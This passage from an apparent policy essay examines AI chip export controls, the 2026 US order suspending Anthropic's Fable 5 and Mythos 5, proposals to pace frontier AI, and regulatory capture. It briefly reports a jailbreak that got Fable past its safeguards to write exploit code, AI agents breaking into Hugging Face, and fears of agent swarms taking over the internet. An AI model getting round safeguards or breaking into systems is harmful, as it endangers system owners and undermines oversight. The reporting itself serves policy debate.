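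Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the H800. It had the processing power of the restricted H100 but slower links, so it reached only one of the limits. In early 2025 Amodei explained to Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that developers could train models in ways that got round the slower links. He said Chinese companies bought many H800s before Commerce closed the loophole in October 2023. Nvidia had offered its first such chip within about a month of the original rule, and the government took a year to respond.

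The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed limit and added lower limits on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below one of the new limits of 2,400. Amodei considered the chip unsuitable for training but good at running finished models. That ability mattered more than it had in 2022, because newer reasoning models need a lot of computation to produce an answer.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
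|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Possible with a licence since January 2026 |

Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* that the Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In December 2025 Trump announced that China could also buy the much more powerful H200 if the US government received a 25% fee. The fee doesn't make the chips any less useful to a Chinese laboratory or army.

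Commerce put this policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now judge each licence application separately instead of presuming they will refuse it. The new ceiling, according to JD Supra, is a score of 21,000, which is just above the score of about 20,900 for a chip made by Nvidia's rival AMD. Officials wrote the new rule to fit existing chips, whereas in 2022 Nvidia had designed a chip to comply with the earlier rule. According to the Bureau's announcement, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

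The H200 is at least as powerful as the H800, which the 2023 correction was meant to keep out of China. The original loophole was a drafting mistake that more careful work might have prevented, but careful drafting can't prevent changes of policy like the later reversals.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler has also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Congress released information about the approvals in November, and Treasury Secretary Bessent responded that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions,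 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

### How many chips China has, and how far behind it is

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. Amodei cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek, whose reasoning model surprised American investors in January 2025, had about 50,000 AI chips of various kinds. These included about 10,000 H100s, which smugglers or foreign shell companies must have supplied. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed these figures. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

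Prosecutors see only a small part of this trade. A smuggling case they unsealed on the day Trump announced the H200 sales involved $160 million worth of chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, often legally.

Amodei argues that the controls were never going to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, but that they can stop it from getting a million, because a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars is very hard to hide. This is a reasonable standard for any limit on compute, since a limit that is sometimes evaded can still constrain the largest training runs, which are usually the ones regulators worry about.

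The best public figures on national compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues large clusters of AI chips. In May 2025 it estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in these clusters and China had 15%. The catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners may be more secretive than American ones, so the true ratio could be quite different from five to one.

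The gap between the two countries' models is smaller than this might suggest. The fall from 9% to 2% that Abiri cites was measured on a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. People voting on everyday questions may not notice a large difference in skill at research or hacking. Epoch AI instead combined many benchmarks into one scale and measured how long Chinese models took to match each American score. In early 2026 it estimated that the delay had averaged seven months since 2023. Most estimates made after Kimi K3's release in July 2026 were between three and seven months.

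### Whether the controls bought time

A calculation helps to show how a large difference in chips can produce such a small delay. In the forecast by Gundlach and colleagues, higher spending, cheaper computing and better methods together multiply the leading developer's effective compute by about 14 every year. A rival with a fifth as much compute, but equally good methods, would be behind by

log 5 / log 14 ≈ 0.6 years

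or about seven months. Now suppose that China would have had twice as much compute without the controls. The same formula gives a lag of about four months, so controls that halved China's compute would have added only about three months to America's lead. The estimates of the lead differ from one another by more than that.

Nobody can say with confidence what the controls achieved, partly because China's lag in months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If effective compute grew 50-fold a year, a fivefold shortage of chips would put China less than five months behind. Faster growth could therefore shrink the lag even while the controls held back as many chips as before. Copying also shortens the lag, since a company can learn from an American model's answers without owning the chips that trained it. Timing adds more uncertainty, because a model released in 2025 may have been trained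 on chips that its developer bought in 2023, under an earlier rule.

People who think the controls worked can point to what Chinese developers themselves have said. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Amodei told Schneider that the controls would give America a margin it could spend on safety. If American companies were two years ahead, they might use six months to make their models safe and still be in front. (He has a commercial interest here, because Chinese developers compete with Anthropic.)

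His example assumed a much longer lead than the three to seven months America has today. Spending six months would use up most or all of that. Delaying a competitor also makes development safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, and American companies didn't slow down during the years when the controls were supposed to be giving them that time.

Opponents of the controls argue that they pushed China to make its own chips and to do more with fewer of them. Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative. Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. If he is right about the dates, the controls can still help in the contest over AI even if China later catches up in chipmaking.

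China's reluctance to buy the H200 supports the substitution argument. In January 2026 Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China presumably turned down the better chips to keep customers for its own. But Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, long before the controls, and the slow American licensing process may also have kept sales low. The controls probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway.

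The evidence that the chip shortage made Chinese researchers more efficient is weaker. DeepSeek trained a strong model cheaply, but Amodei said this fit an industry-wide trend in which costs were falling about fourfold a year, including at American companies with plenty of chips. Even if the shortage inspired better methods, the same researchers would have gone further using those methods with more chips.

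A domestic cap on compute would probably work better than the chip controls have, because an American company couldn't easily smuggle in a data centre and inspectors could visit the ones it had. But the controls do suggest that even a large cut in compute may delay a developer by only months, provided that someone else is still making advances it can copy. A cap that slowed the leading developers would leave followers with less to copy.

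### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for cyberdefence.

At 5:21pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so within hours it suspended both models for every customer, including Americans.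 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular AI model.

The two sides agree on little except what set it off. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them.

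Sacks said that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. When it repeated the test, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If these findings are correct, the order removed an American model for something a Chinese model could still do.

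The government also gave more than one reason. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security (*Scoop*, 2026). That would be a reason to hold back any model this capable, whether or not it could be jailbroken. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* reports a third explanation, that officials suspected that people in China had used the models. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence but didn't explain which military uses the models had made possible. When officials don't have to publish their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order achieved its purpose.

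### What the order stopped

The order stopped sales and barred foreign employees from accessing models their own company had built. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Neither the letter nor any later condition required Anthropic to stop training, and its engineers spent part of the suspension building a new filter against the jailbreak.

The ban on foreign staff was the only part that could have slowed research directly, and it lasted two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that it might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. It is also a crude way to slow research, because it excludes people based on their nationality, regardless of what they are working on.

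Fable 5 was back on sale 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. The withdrawal delayed public use of the model, but there is no sign that it delayed Anthropic's next model by nearly as long. To slow development, an order would have to cover the company's own use of a model in research, by people of any nationality.

As a punishment, though, the 19-day suspension was far more severe than anything in California's SB 53. The invented assumptions that give a cost of about $1.1 billion for a 30-day sales ban give about $700 million for 19 days, which is 700 times the law's maximum fine for a violation. The real loss was probably smaller, because Fable had been on sale for only three days.

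The order was also easy to enforce. Fable 5 disappeared worldwide in an evening, whereas chips have been leaking into China for years despite export controls. The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers, but a closed model has a chokepoint too. It runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can switch it off. Withdrawal orders don't work against open-weight models, though. Once people have downloaded one, nobody can practically contain it, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

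### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Commerce acted with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. It has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler later testified that no other agency had reviewed the order against Anthropic and that the law required no such review.

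Export law covers technology as well as goods, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. To defend the order on these grounds, the government would have to argue that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 releases the technology behind it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the last step is doubtful. A user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to copy it, a process called distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude software in the form that computers run, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from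 it. If the possibility of slow and partial copying doesn't bring that software under the rules, it is hard to see why it should bring a chatbot under them.

Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, at least for dangerous answers, which might themselves be controlled information. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered it. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide the question, and a future Commerce Secretary could send the same letter to another company.

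### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained the new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*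 (2026).

In less than three weeks, the government obtained promises about testing that no American statute requires. That is impressive compared with SB 53, because after seven months under that law California still couldn't say whether anyone was complying. But the promises bind only one company, and they last only as long as the officials who can carry out the threat want them to. A different official could use the same threat to demand something unrelated to safety.

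There was already some reason to suspect favouritism. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new order as proof that he had been right. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar capabilities. But OpenAI announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and would give it only to a small group of vetted partners. The request was voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government act against a company that refused one.

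Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also objects that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can yet prevent all such jailbreaks. A law could address this by specifying how serious a jailbreak must be before officials may act. Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The companies writing the scale have an interest in a high threshold for official action, so a regulator would need to check their work.

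### Testing before release

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It invites developers to give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. An early draft would have made this compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks won a shorter test period and a voluntary scheme. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but Commerce then used a different law to require licences for two models, with fewer safeguards than a licensing statute would probably have had.

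Under earlier agreements, federal scientists could already examine major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that the agreements didn't cover every frontier company or give the public any information about the tests. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The tests missed the technique that Amazon's researchers found within days of the release, so a requirement to test wouldn't necessarily have prevented the crisis.

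The White House finished a detailed framework for the voluntary tests in August 2026 but still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the companies that had read it were mostly large and that open-source developers had been largely left out. Start-ups that can't read the framework can't prepare for the tests. Secrecy costs less than compliance, but it also favours established companies, and the government could quickly remove that advantage by publishing the framework.

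Testing was still voluntary in early December. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers who answer to the president's aides will find it harder to tell them that a favoured company's model is dangerous or a disfavoured company's is safe.

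## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

Testers can also come under pressure from the companies they test. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends its regulators, or the rules themselves, to its own interests. In a passage of *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that Dickinson quotes, George Stigler, of the University of Chicago, wrote that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler thought industries wanted four things from government: money, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and help in keeping prices up.

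His explanation, like Coffee's account of financial reform, depends on how many people share the gains and the losses. Suppose a rule costs each of 250 million people $4 a year, and the $1 billion goes to five companies. Each company gains $200 million a year, so it has good reason to spend a lot on lobbyists to keep the rule, but hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $4. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where trains mostly carried goods too far for trucks to compete.

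AI companies themselves now ask for regulation. If Stigler was right, that is a reason to examine their requests closely.

### Why AI might be prone to capture

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which Dickinson cites, gives three reasons to expect capture in AI. The technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Dickinson adds that hiring experts only partly closes the knowledge gap. A government scientist may understand machine learning well but still have to ask a company, which has an interest in the answer, how it adjusts its models or what it gives up when it makes one safer.

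Dickinson's main example is a privacy law that California rushed through in 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators feared that voters would approve it and that it would then be hard to amend. To prevent this, they passed their own law, partly using wording and advice from industry lobbyists. The companies softened the bill's requirements and obtained vague definitions and useful exceptions instead of trying to block it. Later, when officials wrote the detailed regulations, the big technology firms submitted comments, paid for research papers and hired former government staff.

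So haste helped the lobbyists, as critics of rushed rules would expect. But without the deadline, California might not have passed a privacy law, and Dickinson accepts that this one gave people meaningful new rights. Then in 2020 the same developer put a stronger version to the voters, who approved it.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) interviewed 17 experts to find out how common capture is in AI. They mostly feared that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems politicians work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. These answers are evidence of what informed people worry about, and those worries differ from the usual accusation that AI companies want *heavy* rules to crush small competitors.

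*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The articles came from periods when companies had the most reason to lobby, so the count can't show how common such influence is in general. A case of influence also doesn't prove that a law changed as a result.

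### Fighting rules

AI companies have also tried to prevent regulation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. According to *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*, technology leaders including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the ban would spare American companies a patchwork of state rules that might hold them back against Chinese rivals. Amodei opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The industry had more success in the states, where its lobbying helped weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

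The AI industry has also funded both sides of the regulation debate in elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour strict state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave money to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

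Total spending on lobbying is a poor guide to what the industry wants. Federal disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not whether it supported or opposed them, so a company that spent a million dollars supporting a bill would file much the same form as one that spent a million opposing it.

This split also makes it hard to use capture as a general argument against regulation. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* recommends treating companies that oppose rules with the same suspicion as companies that ask for them. A big company may want a rule because it would hurt smaller rivals, and another may warn the public about capture because it doesn't want to obey the rule. Since some large AI company is now on each side of most bills, a legislator can learn very little from one company's support.

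### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists senior signatories including Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The total soon reached 1,224. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Almost nobody from Elon Musk's xAI signed.

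The letter says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. It adds that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

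Fortune called the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, says it is deliberately ambiguous so that people who disagree about the danger could all sign. Ball signed, saying he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. Another OpenAI employee, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter sacrificed too much for this breadth. In his view, phrases such as "security measures" and "strengthen oversight" make a threat to human survival sound like an ordinary engineering problem.

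OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter these employees signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. People who defend the companies' sincerity sometimes point out that the employees signed against their employers' commercial interests, but that would be strong evidence only if the employers had objected. The request also imposed no burden on the companies at the time.

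It would be just as hard to call the letter regulatory capture. It doesn't ask for money, exclude a competitor or propose a rule that only big companies can meet, and governments could later use the tools it asks for against the companies whose staff signed it. The letter does show that many of the people with the best view of AI research are worried about its speed. Legislators can take that worry seriously without letting the same people write the law.

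### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei (2026) was more specific, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models, he says, are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

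He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

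Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that banks cooperate because the government can fine them heavily. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power. Karpf also argues that pay is a problem. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earns a fifth of that while sitting beside people doing similar work will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company.

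Karpf draws a comparison with Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, depended on Enron for its fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed afterwards, still let companies pay their own auditors but created a board to inspect those auditors. An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates can therefore still be useful, as long as somebody else sets the standards and can punish bad work.

METR's record so far is better than Karpf's argument would lead us to expect, since an evaluator trying to please its host wouldn't have criticised Anthropic's risk report so harshly. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see, and it could end METR's access at any time. A legal right of access would fix that. Amodei asks for such a requirement, but it would cover only a practice Anthropic has already adopted, so it would burden Anthropic less than its competitors. Anthropic therefore gives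 up little by supporting the rule, though that doesn't make it a bad rule.

### An exemption from antitrust law

On his second step, Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's good and bad effects, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

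The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the companies have little reason to expect others to follow. If they sign a contract, they could rely on one another, but the contract would be evidence against them. It is somewhat safer for each company to sign separately with the same auditor. Features that keep companies from breaking a pause, such as monitoring and penalties for cheating, also help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement.

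Safety may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophes caused by AI, but a company that relied on one would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

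The law is strict about agreements between competitors to slow down because the companies can profit at their customers' expense. Suppose three companies each spend $24 billion a year developing new models and release one every four months, mainly because each fears losing customers to the other two. If they agree to release one every eight months, each might save about $12 billion a year, and customers would have no better alternative. The companies would save this money even if nobody used the extra months to make the models safer.

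Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead is encouraged that a leading company wants to slow down, but he also opposes a general exemption. He prefers a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. He also thinks the problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies obeying a law would not be conspiring.

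That last option is also the best protection against capture. Under an exemption, the companies would negotiate how much to slow down and would choose terms that suited them, whereas legislators would set the terms of a statute after a public debate. The companies would still lobby, but they wouldn't have the final say. A statute would take longer, though, because Congress hasn't passed one and the companies could reach an agreement among themselves in weeks. A reasonable compromise would be a short exemption that covers one published agreement and ends when a statute replaces it.

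### What the companies would gain from a slowdown

Ben Thompson, who writes about technology and business strategy, believes that Amodei is sincere and disagrees with him anyway. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that slower progress would also solve several business problems for the leading companies. Models are improving faster than other parts of the business can keep up, and a slowdown would give the companies time to close the gaps. (Thompson calls these gaps "overhangs", but they are different from the stock of unused methods that builds up under a cap.)

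One of Thompson's examples is the software that turns a model into a useful product, for instance by letting it open files or run programs. He used to think that companies such as Anthropic would earn large profits because their models worked best with their own software. He has become less sure for two reasons. He started to build such software himself and found it difficult but possible, and Microsoft's chief executive told him that Microsoft's version can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight developers. If customers can swap models this easily, model companies have a harder time charging high prices, and extra time to build better products around existing models would be valuable to them.

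Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means this as reassurance, but a critic could quote it as an admission that the slowdown would protect developers' commercial interests.

Smaller companies have a different complaint. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report, describes critics who think that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. The effect depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader. If only the leader drops to half speed, the rival draws level after a year. If both drop to half speed, the rival needs a year to reach the point where the leader stands today, which doubles the leader's advantage in time. A slowdown that applies to everyone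 can therefore protect the leaders even if it adds no paperwork costs. Rules that apply only to the most capable models avoid this problem, although they let less cautious developers catch up.

Economists call a coalition of sincere and selfish supporters of the same law "bootleggers and Baptists". In 1983 Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal alcohol when the shops were shut. The R Street Institute applies the theory to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory is a good warning about who may be helping to write a bill, but it doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong. If Sunday drinking had been killing thousands of bystanders, the law might have been worth having even though bootleggers profited from it.

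Karpf doubts that sincerity helps much. He believes Amodei has a conscience, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that moral concern and self-interest can't be made to align. They sometimes do, as for an airline that wants its planes not to crash, but a legislature can't assume they will stay aligned when safety becomes expensive.

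### How to tell capture from agreement

A company's motives are hard to see, but its proposals are often written down. When a rule would serve both safety and profit, a company's support for it is no evidence of capture, because a sincere company and a selfish one would both want it. The parts of a proposal where safety and profit conflict are more informative. A company that repeatedly chooses profit in those parts seems to be attempting capture, while one that accepts real costs seems more likely to be sincere.

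With AI laws, such conflicts arise over a few practical matters:

- whether the company would have to do anything it isn't already doing;
- whether it can choose an undemanding evaluator;
- whether officials could stop it from selling a profitable model;
- whether the rules could become stricter without a new act;
- whether the rule makes life harder for competitors without making them safer.

Embedded evaluators do fairly well on this test if a public body approves them and gives them a legal right of access, but badly if each company can choose or dismiss its own. A broad antitrust exemption also does badly, because it removes a restriction on the companies and lets them decide how to use that freedom. The July letter is too vague to test.

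### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It shows what the company wanted much more clearly than an essay would, because a bill has to specify who may do what. In June, Amodei had said that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), and the draft shows how he might want that power to work.

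The government's power to block a model would be narrow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could use it only if a model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

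Independent evaluators would examine the companies' models and practices and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

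The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would bar the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators or deciding what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

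| What the draft says | For Anthropic | For safety |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must protect their models from theft and deal with escapes and automated research | Extra work | Better than the main rival bill |
| Evaluators certify themselves | Easier audits | Weaker checks |
| Only a federal court can block a model | Protection from arbitrary orders, and from justified ones | Slower, and possible only when disaster is imminent |
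| State laws on frontier AI give way | One set of duties instead of several | Worse unless the federal rules are at least as strong |
| Officials can't set new standards | Predictable rules | Rules that soon fall behind the technology |

The first row counts in Anthropic's favour. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical, thinks those provisions improve on the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill then before Congress. In every other row, the draft puts Anthropic's convenience ahead of safety.

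Fear of officials explains part of this. Commerce had forced Anthropic's best models off the market in June without a hearing or a published standard, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. Hashim accepts that explanation but considers the result indefensible. But the draft would give developers much more than a right to be heard. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. He thinks the bill would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

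The company could have had its protection with less risk to safety. For instance, a law could let Commerce block a model for two weeks and require a judge's approval to extend the block. Officials could then act in an emergency, but they couldn't keep a product off the market indefinitely out of spite. And fear of officials isn't a reason to let evaluators certify themselves.

The draft's power to block models would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which the draft's sponsor considers the clearest warning so far. The break-in helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but it did so little damage that a court would have struggled to find that those agents met the threshold of an imminent risk of a billion dollars in losses.

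The draft fits the kind of capture that the 17 experts feared, in which the industry gets a weak law in place of stronger ones. It doesn't fit Stigler's version well, in which an industry uses the law to keep competitors out. Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should avoid burdening smaller companies, as Lawfare notes, and most of the draft's protections would help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Like other people's bills, the leaked draft is only an opening position, and companies often ask for more than they expect to get. But a legislature that started from this draft would have had to add most of the enforcement itself.

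Encode had supported the July letter, according to Allwork.Space (2026), but Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". By October, people who had agreed in July that the world needed a way to slow down were sharply divided over who should control it.

Anthropic answered within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. But if Congress overrode the state laws first and left the standards for later, California would lose its powers immediately, and the standards might never follow.

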